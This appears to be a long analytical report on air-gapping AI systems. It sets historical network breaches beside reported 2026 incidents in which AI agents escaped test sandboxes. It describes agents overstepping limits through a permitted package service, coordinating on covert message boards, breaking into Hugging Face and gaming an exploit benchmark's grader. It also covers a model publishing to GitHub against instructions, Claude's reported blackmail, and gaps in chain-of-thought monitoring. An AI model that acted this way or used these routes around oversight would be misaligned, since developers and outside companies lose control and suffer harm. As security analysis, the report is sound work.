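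Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. They did not show that so few documents could teach a model subtler, more dangerous behavior, or that the finding holds for models far larger than 13 billion weights. The finding is still a problem for anyone who relies on isolation, because the poison travels inside training data that the developer brings in on purpose. A model on an air-gapped computer would learn from it as readily as one on a connected computer. Isolation does stop new poison from arriving after the developer has closed the collection. It also keeps the text from changing while people search it for poison, whereas the live web can change during a search.

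Harmful text need not come from an enemy. Anthropic found in earlier tests that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This is Anthropic's own diagnosis, and the causes of a model's behaviour are hard to establish. If it is right, the company removed the behaviour from its newer models by changing how it trained them, and disconnecting the older models would not have undone the effect of text they had already been trained on.

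Prompt injection attacks a model during use rather than during training. The agent has to fetch the attacker's web page or email, mistake hidden text for a command and carry it out, and usually the result has to get back to the attacker. An isolated agent reads pages the developer has saved, which the attacker can no longer change. If a saved page already contains an instruction to send private data somewhere, the data can't leave. An instruction to delete files or falsify an answer would still work inside the isolated system.

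Tests have measured the danger to connected agents. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic described 123 test cases of attacks on an early version of its browser agent. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. Models have since become harder to fool. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of such attacks. That result is reassuring about the attacks in the benchmark, but real attackers can keep trying new ones.

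### What happens to the system's aims

Isolation limits what a model can reach but doesn't change its aims. Anthropic is repairing or removing the training environments that it partly blames for its agents' habit of seeking loopholes. An environment with the same fault would teach the same habit offline, but no outsiders would be hurt, so none would complain.

Those aims matter again once the developer releases the model. VirasoroVirtual's *Anthropic desconecta a sus IA de internet tras fallas* (2026) quotes Von Arx's argument that the models have to be aligned at some point, because an AI that never has internet access in use is not a very useful tool. Anthropic cut live access for its internal tests, but its October report announced no change to web access in the products it sells, so customers' agents still encounter live websites. Released models do have safeguards that some test versions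 lack. But The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic doubts whether alignment training is enough on its own and wants several layers of protection as models become more capable.

### Time to notice, and the risk of false confidence

The best argument for isolation is that it keeps a model's mistakes where the developer can undo them. Developers rarely know at once that a model has picked up a bad habit. If the model was isolated in the meantime, they can delete the damaged files, restore an earlier version of the weights, repair the training environment and start again.

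Mistakes can go undiscovered for a long time. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), 19 of the visa applications went out in August 2025, which would mean that more than a year passed before Anthropic told the State Department. If those tests had run on stored pages, the company could have been just as slow without affecting anyone outside it.

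OpenAI has made a similar case for caution in general. In July 2026 it described an internal model that had got round its sandbox and, against instructions, published test results on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, the company said that because use of the model was "limited and monitored", it could find the problems, pause access, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access. This supports the argument only in part. OpenAI had time to pause access and make repairs mainly because it was monitoring the model. The sandbox had already failed, and the company could not be sure of recalling what the model had made public.

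Time also helps little unless people use it well. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised OpenAI for taking the model offline but did not accept monitoring as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. He argued that the method can work if a developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". Anthropic's October measures raise the same question. In the company's tests, its new detection and blocking tools stopped every case in the report, but it already knew about those cases.

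A more direct objection is that a boundary can make people careless, as in the three July break-ins involving Anthropic's models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models reached the internet while working in or with a test environment that another company ran. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them. They were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

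Testers commonly remove safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, and they don't always rely on isolation when they do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, had internet access by design, and took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems. The evidence therefore doesn't quite show that Anthropic left the safeguards off because it believed in the boundary. False confidence probably did its harm in July because people who think a machine is offline have little reason to watch its outgoing traffic.

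A model's good behaviour inside the boundary can also mislead people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned its models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise, and may behave differently when they do. A stored copy of the web could make tests easier to recognise, because pages that never change and forms that do nothing are clues that the model's actions have no outside effects. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that models are getting better at spotting artificial data and inconsistent tool responses.

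Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's researchers were surprised to find that models which reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so offline results can help a developer choose between two models, but they are a poor guide to how often either one will misbehave on the live web.

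## How disconnected networks become connected again

People who run an isolated system regularly have to move something across its boundary, and each transfer is an exception to the isolation. In the best-documented cases, the exceptions seemed sensible to the people who made them but became dangerous because nobody kept track of them, or because malicious software could travel by the same route as the legitimate files.

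Software needs updates because people keep finding flaws in it. Operators of an isolated computer have to carry the updates in or connect it long enough to fetch them, and either method gives attackers a possible way in. Without the updates, though, the computer is more vulnerable to attacks that arrive by other routes. The security company ESET (2021), which studied attacks on air-gapped networks, counted more than ten critical flaws in a decade just in how Windows handles shortcut files. Microsoft patched them, but an isolated computer that never received the patches would stay vulnerable to any drive with a malicious shortcut on it.

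The people who use the system also need fresh data. When the system breaks down, the specialist who understands it often works for the supplier, and either arrives with a laptop or asks for a remote connection. Managers want reports, and copying figures by hand is slow, so someone links the system to the office network. That link tends to become permanent because managers want new figures every day.

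### A consultant's line into a nuclear plant

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had network isolation rather than an air gap. The plant's network was connected to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear, and a firewall separated the corporate network from the outside world. Plant staff believed the firewall protected them, according to OODA Loop (2003), a security news site.

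One of FirstEnergy's consultants, which supplied software that ran on a server, had a T1 line (a leased digital telephone line) from its own network to FirstEnergy's, presumably so it could maintain the software remotely. The line joined the corporate network behind the firewall, so the firewall didn't check any traffic that came through it.

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft database program. Every infected machine sent copies to random addresses. FirstEnergy's firewall blocked this kind of traffic, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the worm infected a server at the consultant's company and spread over the T1 line to the corporate network and then to the plant. Its traffic overloaded the plant's network until the computers could not communicate. Operators lost a display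 of the reactor's safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

Nobody was in danger. CBS News reported that the plant had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel, and that the two affected systems did not formally count as safety equipment. The safety display's analogue backup kept working. The commission judged the event not significant because the worm had not affected the functions that control and protect the plant.

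FirstEnergy had missed two chances to prevent the infection. In February 2002 the commission had warned plant operators about outside connections that bypass network protections. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the engineers in charge of the plant's computers. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw in July 2002, more than six months before the worm appeared, but the plant's engineers didn't know about it. The company's investigation later traced the infection to the consultant's line. Slammer was easy to notice because it flooded the network. An intruder who used the same line to copy a few files might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

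### Links that nobody had counted

Davis-Besse was infected through a single line, but many industrial networks had far more than one. Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's centre for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, testified under oath on 25 May 2011 that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, inspectors had never found an operations network (the computers that run the machinery) separated from the company's business network. He said they found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in some extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

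McGurk did not say who had made the connections or why. Daily reports and remote maintenance are likely reasons, and different departments could easily have added links over the years without telling one another. He said many of these systems were 10, 20 or even 30 years old, and that their owners could not simply add modern protection. The owners therefore had to put them in a secure enclosure or otherwise reduce the risk of running them on a connected network.

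His figures need some caution because he gave them orally, without explaining how his teams counted a connection, and they are now 15 years old. The companies were not a random sample, since they had volunteered for inspection, some of them because they already had an intruder. This may have skewed the count upward if companies in trouble had more connections than usual, or downward if companies that invited inspectors were more careful. A connection to the business network gives an intruder already in that network a way to reach the machinery, but it is not a connection to the internet. Even so, selection alone is unlikely to explain why his teams did not find one separated network in hundreds of inspections. The average of 11 is much less certain than the finding that connections were common.

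### How small risks add up

McGurk gave no figure for how often intruders misuse a connection, so the following example is illustrative. Suppose a network has 11 connections, and each has a 1% chance of being misused in any given month. Over a year, that makes 11 × 12 = 132 chances for misuse. The probability that none occurs is 0.99^132, or about 27%, so the probability of at least one is about 73%.

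A network with only one such connection would have about an 11% chance of a failure in the year. Sensible people end up with a badly exposed network partly because they approve connections one at a time. The manager who approves the eleventh weighs its benefit against a monthly risk of 1%, as others did for the first ten. Each decision may be defensible, but nobody decided to accept the combined risk of 73% for the year.

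The same arithmetic is a reason to close connections as well as strengthen them. If the owner closed eight of the 11, the annual risk would fall to about 30%. Making all 11 four times safer would reduce it to about 28%, but could cost much more.

These calculations assume that the failures are independent, but real failures often aren't. Several connections may run the same unpatched software or belong to the same contractor, so a single worm could get through all of them. If all 11 always failed together, the chance of any failure in the year would drop from 73% to about 11%, but a failure would open every connection at once. The expected number of connection failures over the year would still be 1.32.

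The 1% might also be an average across very different networks. If half of all networks had perfectly safe connections and each connection in the other half had a 2% monthly risk of failure, about 47% of networks would have a failure within a year. An owner who did not know which half his network belonged to would estimate his risk at 47%, but the true figure would be either zero or about 93%.

The first failure can also make later ones more likely, because an intruder who is inside can look for other connections or create new ones, so counting failures as separate events understates the harm. This doesn't change the 73%, which concerns only whether a first failure happens.

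### What people carry across

An owner can remove every cable and radio link to other networks, but people can still carry in malicious software on portable drives.

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found a worm called Agent.btz on two classified US military networks, one carrying secret material and the other top-secret material. Such networks are typically air-gapped, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011). But *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes both as having very thin connections to the public internet, so they may not have met the strict definition of an air gap. The worm arrived on a removable drive, so it did not need those connections to get in.

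Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection, and nobody has established whose it was. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the breach in a magazine article, which the Pentagon's press service summarised in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010). He wrote that someone had plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In a later talk, reported by CHDS, a US homeland-security centre, he said that someone had been transferring data from the unclassified network to the classified one, and that until then the department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks. Nakashima's sources thought it likely that someone in Afghanistan, where most of the infections occurred, had first used the drive in an internet café.

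Officers in the field relied on these drives to download combat imagery and share after-action reports, and many objected when the Pentagon banned the drives in November 2008. The ban lasted until February 2010.

An NSA analyst discovered the worm by noticing the signals it sent out to request instructions. The analyst belonged to a team that the agency had set up in 2006 to look for suspicious activity inside secure networks. Officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence that the worm reached its controllers or delivered any secret documents. If it did neither, the isolation failed to keep the worm out but still stopped it from communicating with its controllers. But an officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had taken and whether any of it had got out.

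People also disagreed about whether the breach was a deliberate attack. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service. Some of the troops who had fought the worm doubted this, because the worm was a variant of a three-year-old program that Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn conceded that it was not a very capable threat, but argued that this made the breach more worrying, since something so weak had compromised classified networks. This argument holds whoever sent the worm. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, partly because the military knew so little about its own equipment. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

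Stuxnet, a worm built for sabotage, became public in 2010. *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*, an article in the US trade publication Urgent Communications, reports that it crippled a uranium enrichment facility and lists it among the attacks that depended on a USB drive. The worm used a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files to run without anyone deliberately starting it. Checking a drive before opening any of its files may therefore be too late to stop a worm of this kind.

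How Stuxnet entered the facility is less certain than many retellings suggest. The Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying* gives a brief second-hand account, in which Siemens-made equipment at an Iranian nuclear site began to malfunction and a security team from Belarus found evidence that someone had physically planted the worm. The account does not identify the carrier, who may not have known what the drive contained. Either way, a plant that runs on programmed machinery can hardly avoid bringing in files, because engineers have to install and revise the programs.

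Stuxnet also shows why the partial success of 2008 is only limited reassurance. An isolated network can still keep a spying program that has entered it from sending out what it finds, but a sabotage program can do its damage without sending anything back. McGurk made a similar point to Congress when he contrasted the usual theft of information with what Stuxnet left behind.

### Seventeen toolkits and the same kind of drive

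To see how attackers usually cross an air gap, ESET compared all the publicly known malware frameworks for air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. ESET found 17 over 15 years, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or autorun files, which Windows could start automatically when someone plugged in a drive. Researchers have crossed air gaps in experiments using heat, sound or radio signals, but ESET found no confirmed attack that used them.

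Most frameworks begin with an internet-connected computer, which the attackers infect by ordinary means such as a malicious email attachment. When an employee plugs a drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. The employee, unaware of the attack, later takes the drive to the isolated machine, where the malware runs and collects files. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends the files to the attackers. In the rarer frameworks that involve no connected computer, ESET believes an accomplice on site handles the drive.

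About half of the frameworks could only carry information out, so their developers had to decide in advance which files to steal. The others could also carry commands in, though most supported only a few simple ones.

Some of the uniformity in ESET's 17-out-of-17 result may come from how the company defined and found its cases. It counted only malware with a hidden offline means of communication, so a case like Davis-Besse would not qualify. Security companies also discover much new malware through automatic reports from their products, and products on isolated machines send none. Several frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew three of the 17 only from leaked documents, with no samples to examine. The list could therefore be missing a method that is harder to detect. Still, the study strongly supports ESET's advice to deal with USB drives before more exotic methods.

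Later cases fit the same pattern. In 2024 ESET described how the spying group GoldenJackal had attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. The group had built two sets of tools for attacking air-gapped systems within five years, which ESET considered unusual because such tools take so much work to build.

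The tools used at the embassy depended on the same drive going back and forth. On its first trip to the isolated computer, the drive brought in the malware, probably disguised as a folder that the user would open. It returned with a description of the computer, which the malware on the connected machine sent to the attackers. They sent back more programs, and on the next trip the malware already on the isolated computer ran these without the user clicking on anything. ESET inferred parts of this sequence. It never found out how the group first got in, and it never captured the program that must have copied stolen files from the isolated computer to the drive.

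The newest example is a campaign that researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributed to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a program that hides the files on a removable drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. Someone who tries to open one of those files on another computer starts the malware instead. A second program uses removable drives to carry commands to isolated machines and bring back the results. The report shows that attackers still think this route is worth pursuing, but Park identifies no air-gapped victim, so it doesn't show that the campaign succeeded.

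### Which defences the cases support

The evidence for these defences comes mainly from working out what each measure would have stopped, and from a few changes that owners made afterwards. None of these cases was a controlled test of a defence.

One measure is a scanning station, a separate computer on which staff check every drive before plugging it into the isolated network. It might well have caught Agent.btz, because the Finnish security company F-Secure had already analysed and named the worm after it appeared on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008, four months before the NSA found it. A scanner that only recognises known malware would probably have missed the tools GoldenJackal used against an embassy, which nobody publicly described until 2024.

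A stricter station can copy only the expected types of file onto a clean drive and leave out shortcuts and autorun files. That would interfere with the methods in more than three-quarters of ESET's frameworks, even if the malware itself was new. It would not reliably stop a malicious document or a tampered installer, and staff have to bring in installers to update software. The isolated computers therefore need their own protection. Turning off autorun is a simple way to limit worms like Agent.btz, as Shachtman points out. ESET, which sells security software, also recommends running it and keeping it up to date, which requires another regular crossing of the air gap.

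The Pentagon's ban on removable drives is the closest we have to a real test of a much stricter rule. New infections subsided in early 2009, a few months after the ban began. But the NSA had also found a way to make the worm shut itself down, and staff were taking infected computers offline and reformatting their disks. The ban probably helped, but we can't tell how much from this episode.

A data diode that lets data out but not in suits a plant whose managers only need to read reports. In a statement reproduced by the mailing list Information Security News, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that its rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only communication. The worm did not affect the control and protection functions at Davis-Besse, which is consistent with the rule having worked. This is weak evidence, though, because the commission did not credit the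 rule with stopping the worm, and the reactor was already shut down.

An owner worried mainly about spies needs the opposite rule, that drives may go in but never come out. This would have stopped the 17 malware frameworks ESET studied from carrying stolen files out on drives, but not Stuxnet's sabotage. Under this rule, officers who needed to share reports from a classified machine would have needed another, better-controlled way to send them.

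Expiry dates deal with exceptions that outlast their purpose by closing each connection on a set date unless someone asks to renew it and gives a reason. FirstEnergy's consultant was still using the T1 line, so an expiry date would not necessarily have closed it, but someone might have noticed during a renewal that the line bypassed the firewall. None of the owners in these cases appears to have used expiry dates, so the argument for them rests mostly on the arithmetic. They should help a network with many forgotten links much more than one whose few links are all in daily use.

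An audit of actual connections starts with the equipment and its traffic instead of the owner's records. After the Slammer infection, Davis-Besse required its network staff to document every external connection, and installed a firewall between the plant and corporate networks. The list was a sensible improvement, but a list includes only the connections that somebody reports. McGurk's inspectors looked for connections at the companies themselves, and his testimony is good evidence that on-site inspection finds them. He gave no figures for how many of those connections the companies then closed, or for any resulting drop in intrusions.

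An audit finds only what is connected on the day it is done, so somebody also has to watch the traffic inside an isolated network. The best evidence for this is the NSA's discovery of Agent.btz, which came from an analyst looking for suspicious signals on networks that senior officials believed were impenetrable. Even then, the team could not tell how long the worm had been there.

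## AI systems that got out through a service left open

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from tests and training runs that should have kept them off it. Their computers had network isolation rather than an air gap, and the agents got through where the isolating software made an exception, had a flaw or had the wrong setting. The Slammer worm entered the Davis-Besse plant through a similar exception, but the agents' traffic went outwards, and the owners had started the agents themselves.

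### A permitted service with its own connection

OpenAI runs the commands that models issue during training and testing inside sandboxes, and for many tasks it had switched off internet access. The agents still needed packages, ready-made code that programmers install instead of writing everything themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company therefore let the sandboxes contact a package service, a commercial product running on OpenAI's own computers. The service had internet access so that it could download the packages.

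OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for safety. According to its technical report, published the same day, 26 August, the service meant that the sandboxes did not have to contact public package sites directly, which reduced outside access and made installation more reliable.

An agent in a sandbox can reach the internet through any service it can contact that has internet access and can be made to send requests the agent chooses. Blocking the sandbox's own internet traffic doesn't prevent this, because the requests come from the service. An allowlist names only the services the sandbox can contact directly, so the operator also has to check what each of those services can reach, and what those destinations can reach in turn.

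The service also connected the agents to one another. Many used the same copy of it with the same login, and according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the service doesn't appear to be designed to keep users from communicating through it. OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, in separate sandboxes, but if one agent can write to a shared service and another can read what it wrote, they have a covert channel.

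### From a missing file to a break-in

The first known file that an agent wrote to the service dates from 20 April. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first message. It could not get a protein database file that its task depended on, so it asked whether any other agent had the file. The next day other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had got the service to send requests to the internet for them, partly by using information from the board.

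Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated job wrote files to Hugging Face through another permitted service, a web cache that OpenAI provided for controlled browsing. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in, but the incident suggests that the problem extended beyond one product.

On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the package service. Heavy use by agents brought the service down on 4 July. The next day OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the routes they had found. A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

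The repair lasted less than 47 hours. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through a different flaw in the rebuilt service. By that evening they also had a new message board. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the sandboxes could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet, so another flaw let the agents out again.

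On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly. On 11 July, agents used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to start running commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 of the processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

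Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert came 68 days after the first note and more than 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

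### How the message board spread the problem

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the second message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

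A shared board lets every agent benefit from one agent's discovery. Suppose that 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%, and on average two succeed. Only those two get out if the agents can't communicate, but with a shared board they can pass the method to every agent that reads the board. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI reports that its agents did share their ways of reaching the internet.

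The board also weakened the agents' restraint. Some agents refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics. But one agent that had paused because the attack was unauthorised went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a message telling it to go. METR adds that other companies' agents have also reportedly improvised message boards during incidents.

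METR's totals are fairly reliable. It worked from a copy of the board's contents and traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors. From this check, it concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. Its findings about what the agents were trying to do are less certain. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that their analysis was deliberately misleading.

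OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. METR puts the formal start at 26 June, but says that virtually everything it read came from 7 July or later. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and METR states that the report notes any other removal important to its conclusions. OpenAI remains almost the only source for what happened in May and most of June.

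### Why the agents went looking

The tests in July used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

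Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. That is well above the 22% of tasks left unsolved, perhaps because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag and not how the agent obtained it, so models may have received credit for some impossible tasks. The estimate could also be too high.

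An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another way to earn the reward, and more time to look, because the work never naturally ends. OpenAI found that agents which did more reasoning were more likely to join the board, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products permit. The 93% figure doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of time.

Isolation had made some of the tasks impossible. The agent that left the first note on 12 May needed a file that it could not download. Four days earlier, another agent had tried to get online through the package service because its spreadsheet task referred to documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant to set such tasks. A developer that switches off internet access without checking which tasks depend on it gives its agents a reason to get around the restriction.

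Impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour, since earlier models had often given up when they met an obstacle. The main model in the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also been in training while the first message board existed and the route to the internet was open. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which made further cheating more likely. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

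If this diagnosis is right, an open service is more dangerous when the AI system is still learning than when its weights are frozen. The rebuild on 6 July erased the board's messages but would have left intact any habit that training had already put into the model's weights. The board's quick return is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. METR found that the agent that started the main board in July didn't know about an earlier one and got the idea after noticing traces of other agents in the service. A model without the habit might have made the same discovery. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

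OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, while METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had found a general way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into another company largely to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

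Both accounts describe reward hacking, and neither gives any sign that the agents wanted freedom for its own sake.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first came in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access.

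A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and recognised that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI. Some of their colleagues had seen the board in May, and others had identified it in June, but the warnings had not reached the people who needed them, as at FirstEnergy before the Slammer infection. OpenAI therefore repaired the service without dealing with the agents' coordination, and restarted the tests two days later.

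OpenAI blames part of the delay on a gap in its monitoring. It already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI system reads the reasoning a model writes while it works and flags anything suspicious. This monitoring covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

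The claim is plausible, because the agents often stated in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company. But it is a hindsight judgment by a company that has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. METR's remit did not include the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, so no outsider has checked the claim. Even if it is correct, the warning might have come after the agents had left the sandbox. They had been online for a little over three days when they first extracted data from Hugging Face, and a warning one day before the breach would have fallen in the middle of that period.

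An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The people who received the 27 June alert understood much of what was happening but let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the protections it gives its customers, as testers commonly do. In later experiments, the company found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Without such protections, the tests relied much more on isolation to contain models that were looking for ways around it.

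### A public post and a wrong setting

An OpenAI model published its results on GitHub while working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had told the model to report only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the competition's instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that let it submit them there, a step on which earlier models had given up.

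OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the post during a test by another company. The leak was harmless and perhaps useful to the competitors.

Before restoring internal access to the model, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. In its account, published on 20 July, it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then. The same day, its security staff linked the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't contradict the statement, which was about staff using one model under close monitoring, because it came from tests that did not have those monitors. But good results from monitored runs are weak evidence of how models behave in unmonitored runs.

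In the cases that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the models didn't have to break out because the test machines were already online. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew the machines were connected. The three incidents came from six test runs, the earliest in April, or about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. That rate is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves when it has a connection it shouldn't have, because Anthropic did not report how many of the runs were online.

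The models' instructions made the mistake worse. Claude had been told it was offline, so it generally treated the real companies it came across as part of the exercise. In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the host site removed it about an hour later. Falsely telling a model that it is isolated can therefore be more dangerous than telling it nothing, because the model then has a reason to think its actions are harmless.

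Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out. This is a fair account of how the models got online, but it is less convincing about what they did afterwards. In all four runs of the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but kept attacking it. In another incident, a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign, but rightly warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a trend.

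Wrong settings are much easier to prevent than unknown flaws. Before a test begins, staff can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the test if they succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking all internet access paths beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

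Like Anthropic, OpenAI had trouble at outside testers. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits. It attributed the incidents to a combination of test configurations, controls and the models' growing abilities. A developer that secures its own network may still depend on settings that another company controls.

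### The time it takes to stop a run

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of one of the machines that ran the package service and gained administrator access to a research cluster. At first nobody knew that the alert was related to ExploitGym, so responders presumably spent some of that time finding the source. Agents in another run regained administrator rights over the package service using keys and working code that earlier agents had left there. Stopping a run is therefore not enough unless staff also remove the keys and code its agents left behind.

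On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in a sandbox that should have had no internet access. It sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. If the alert was severe enough for the new 30-minute rule to apply, OpenAI exceeded its limit by at least an hour and a half.

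This was still a large improvement on July, when the agents were online for more than 11 days before someone stopped them in response to an alert. A two-hour delay would probably have protected Hugging Face's data, since the agents took about three days to reach it from their first outside website. It would have left little time on 19 July, when agents took control of a machine less than four hours after the alert. The automatic stop matters most in cases like that, and OpenAI didn't discover that it was faulty until it was needed.

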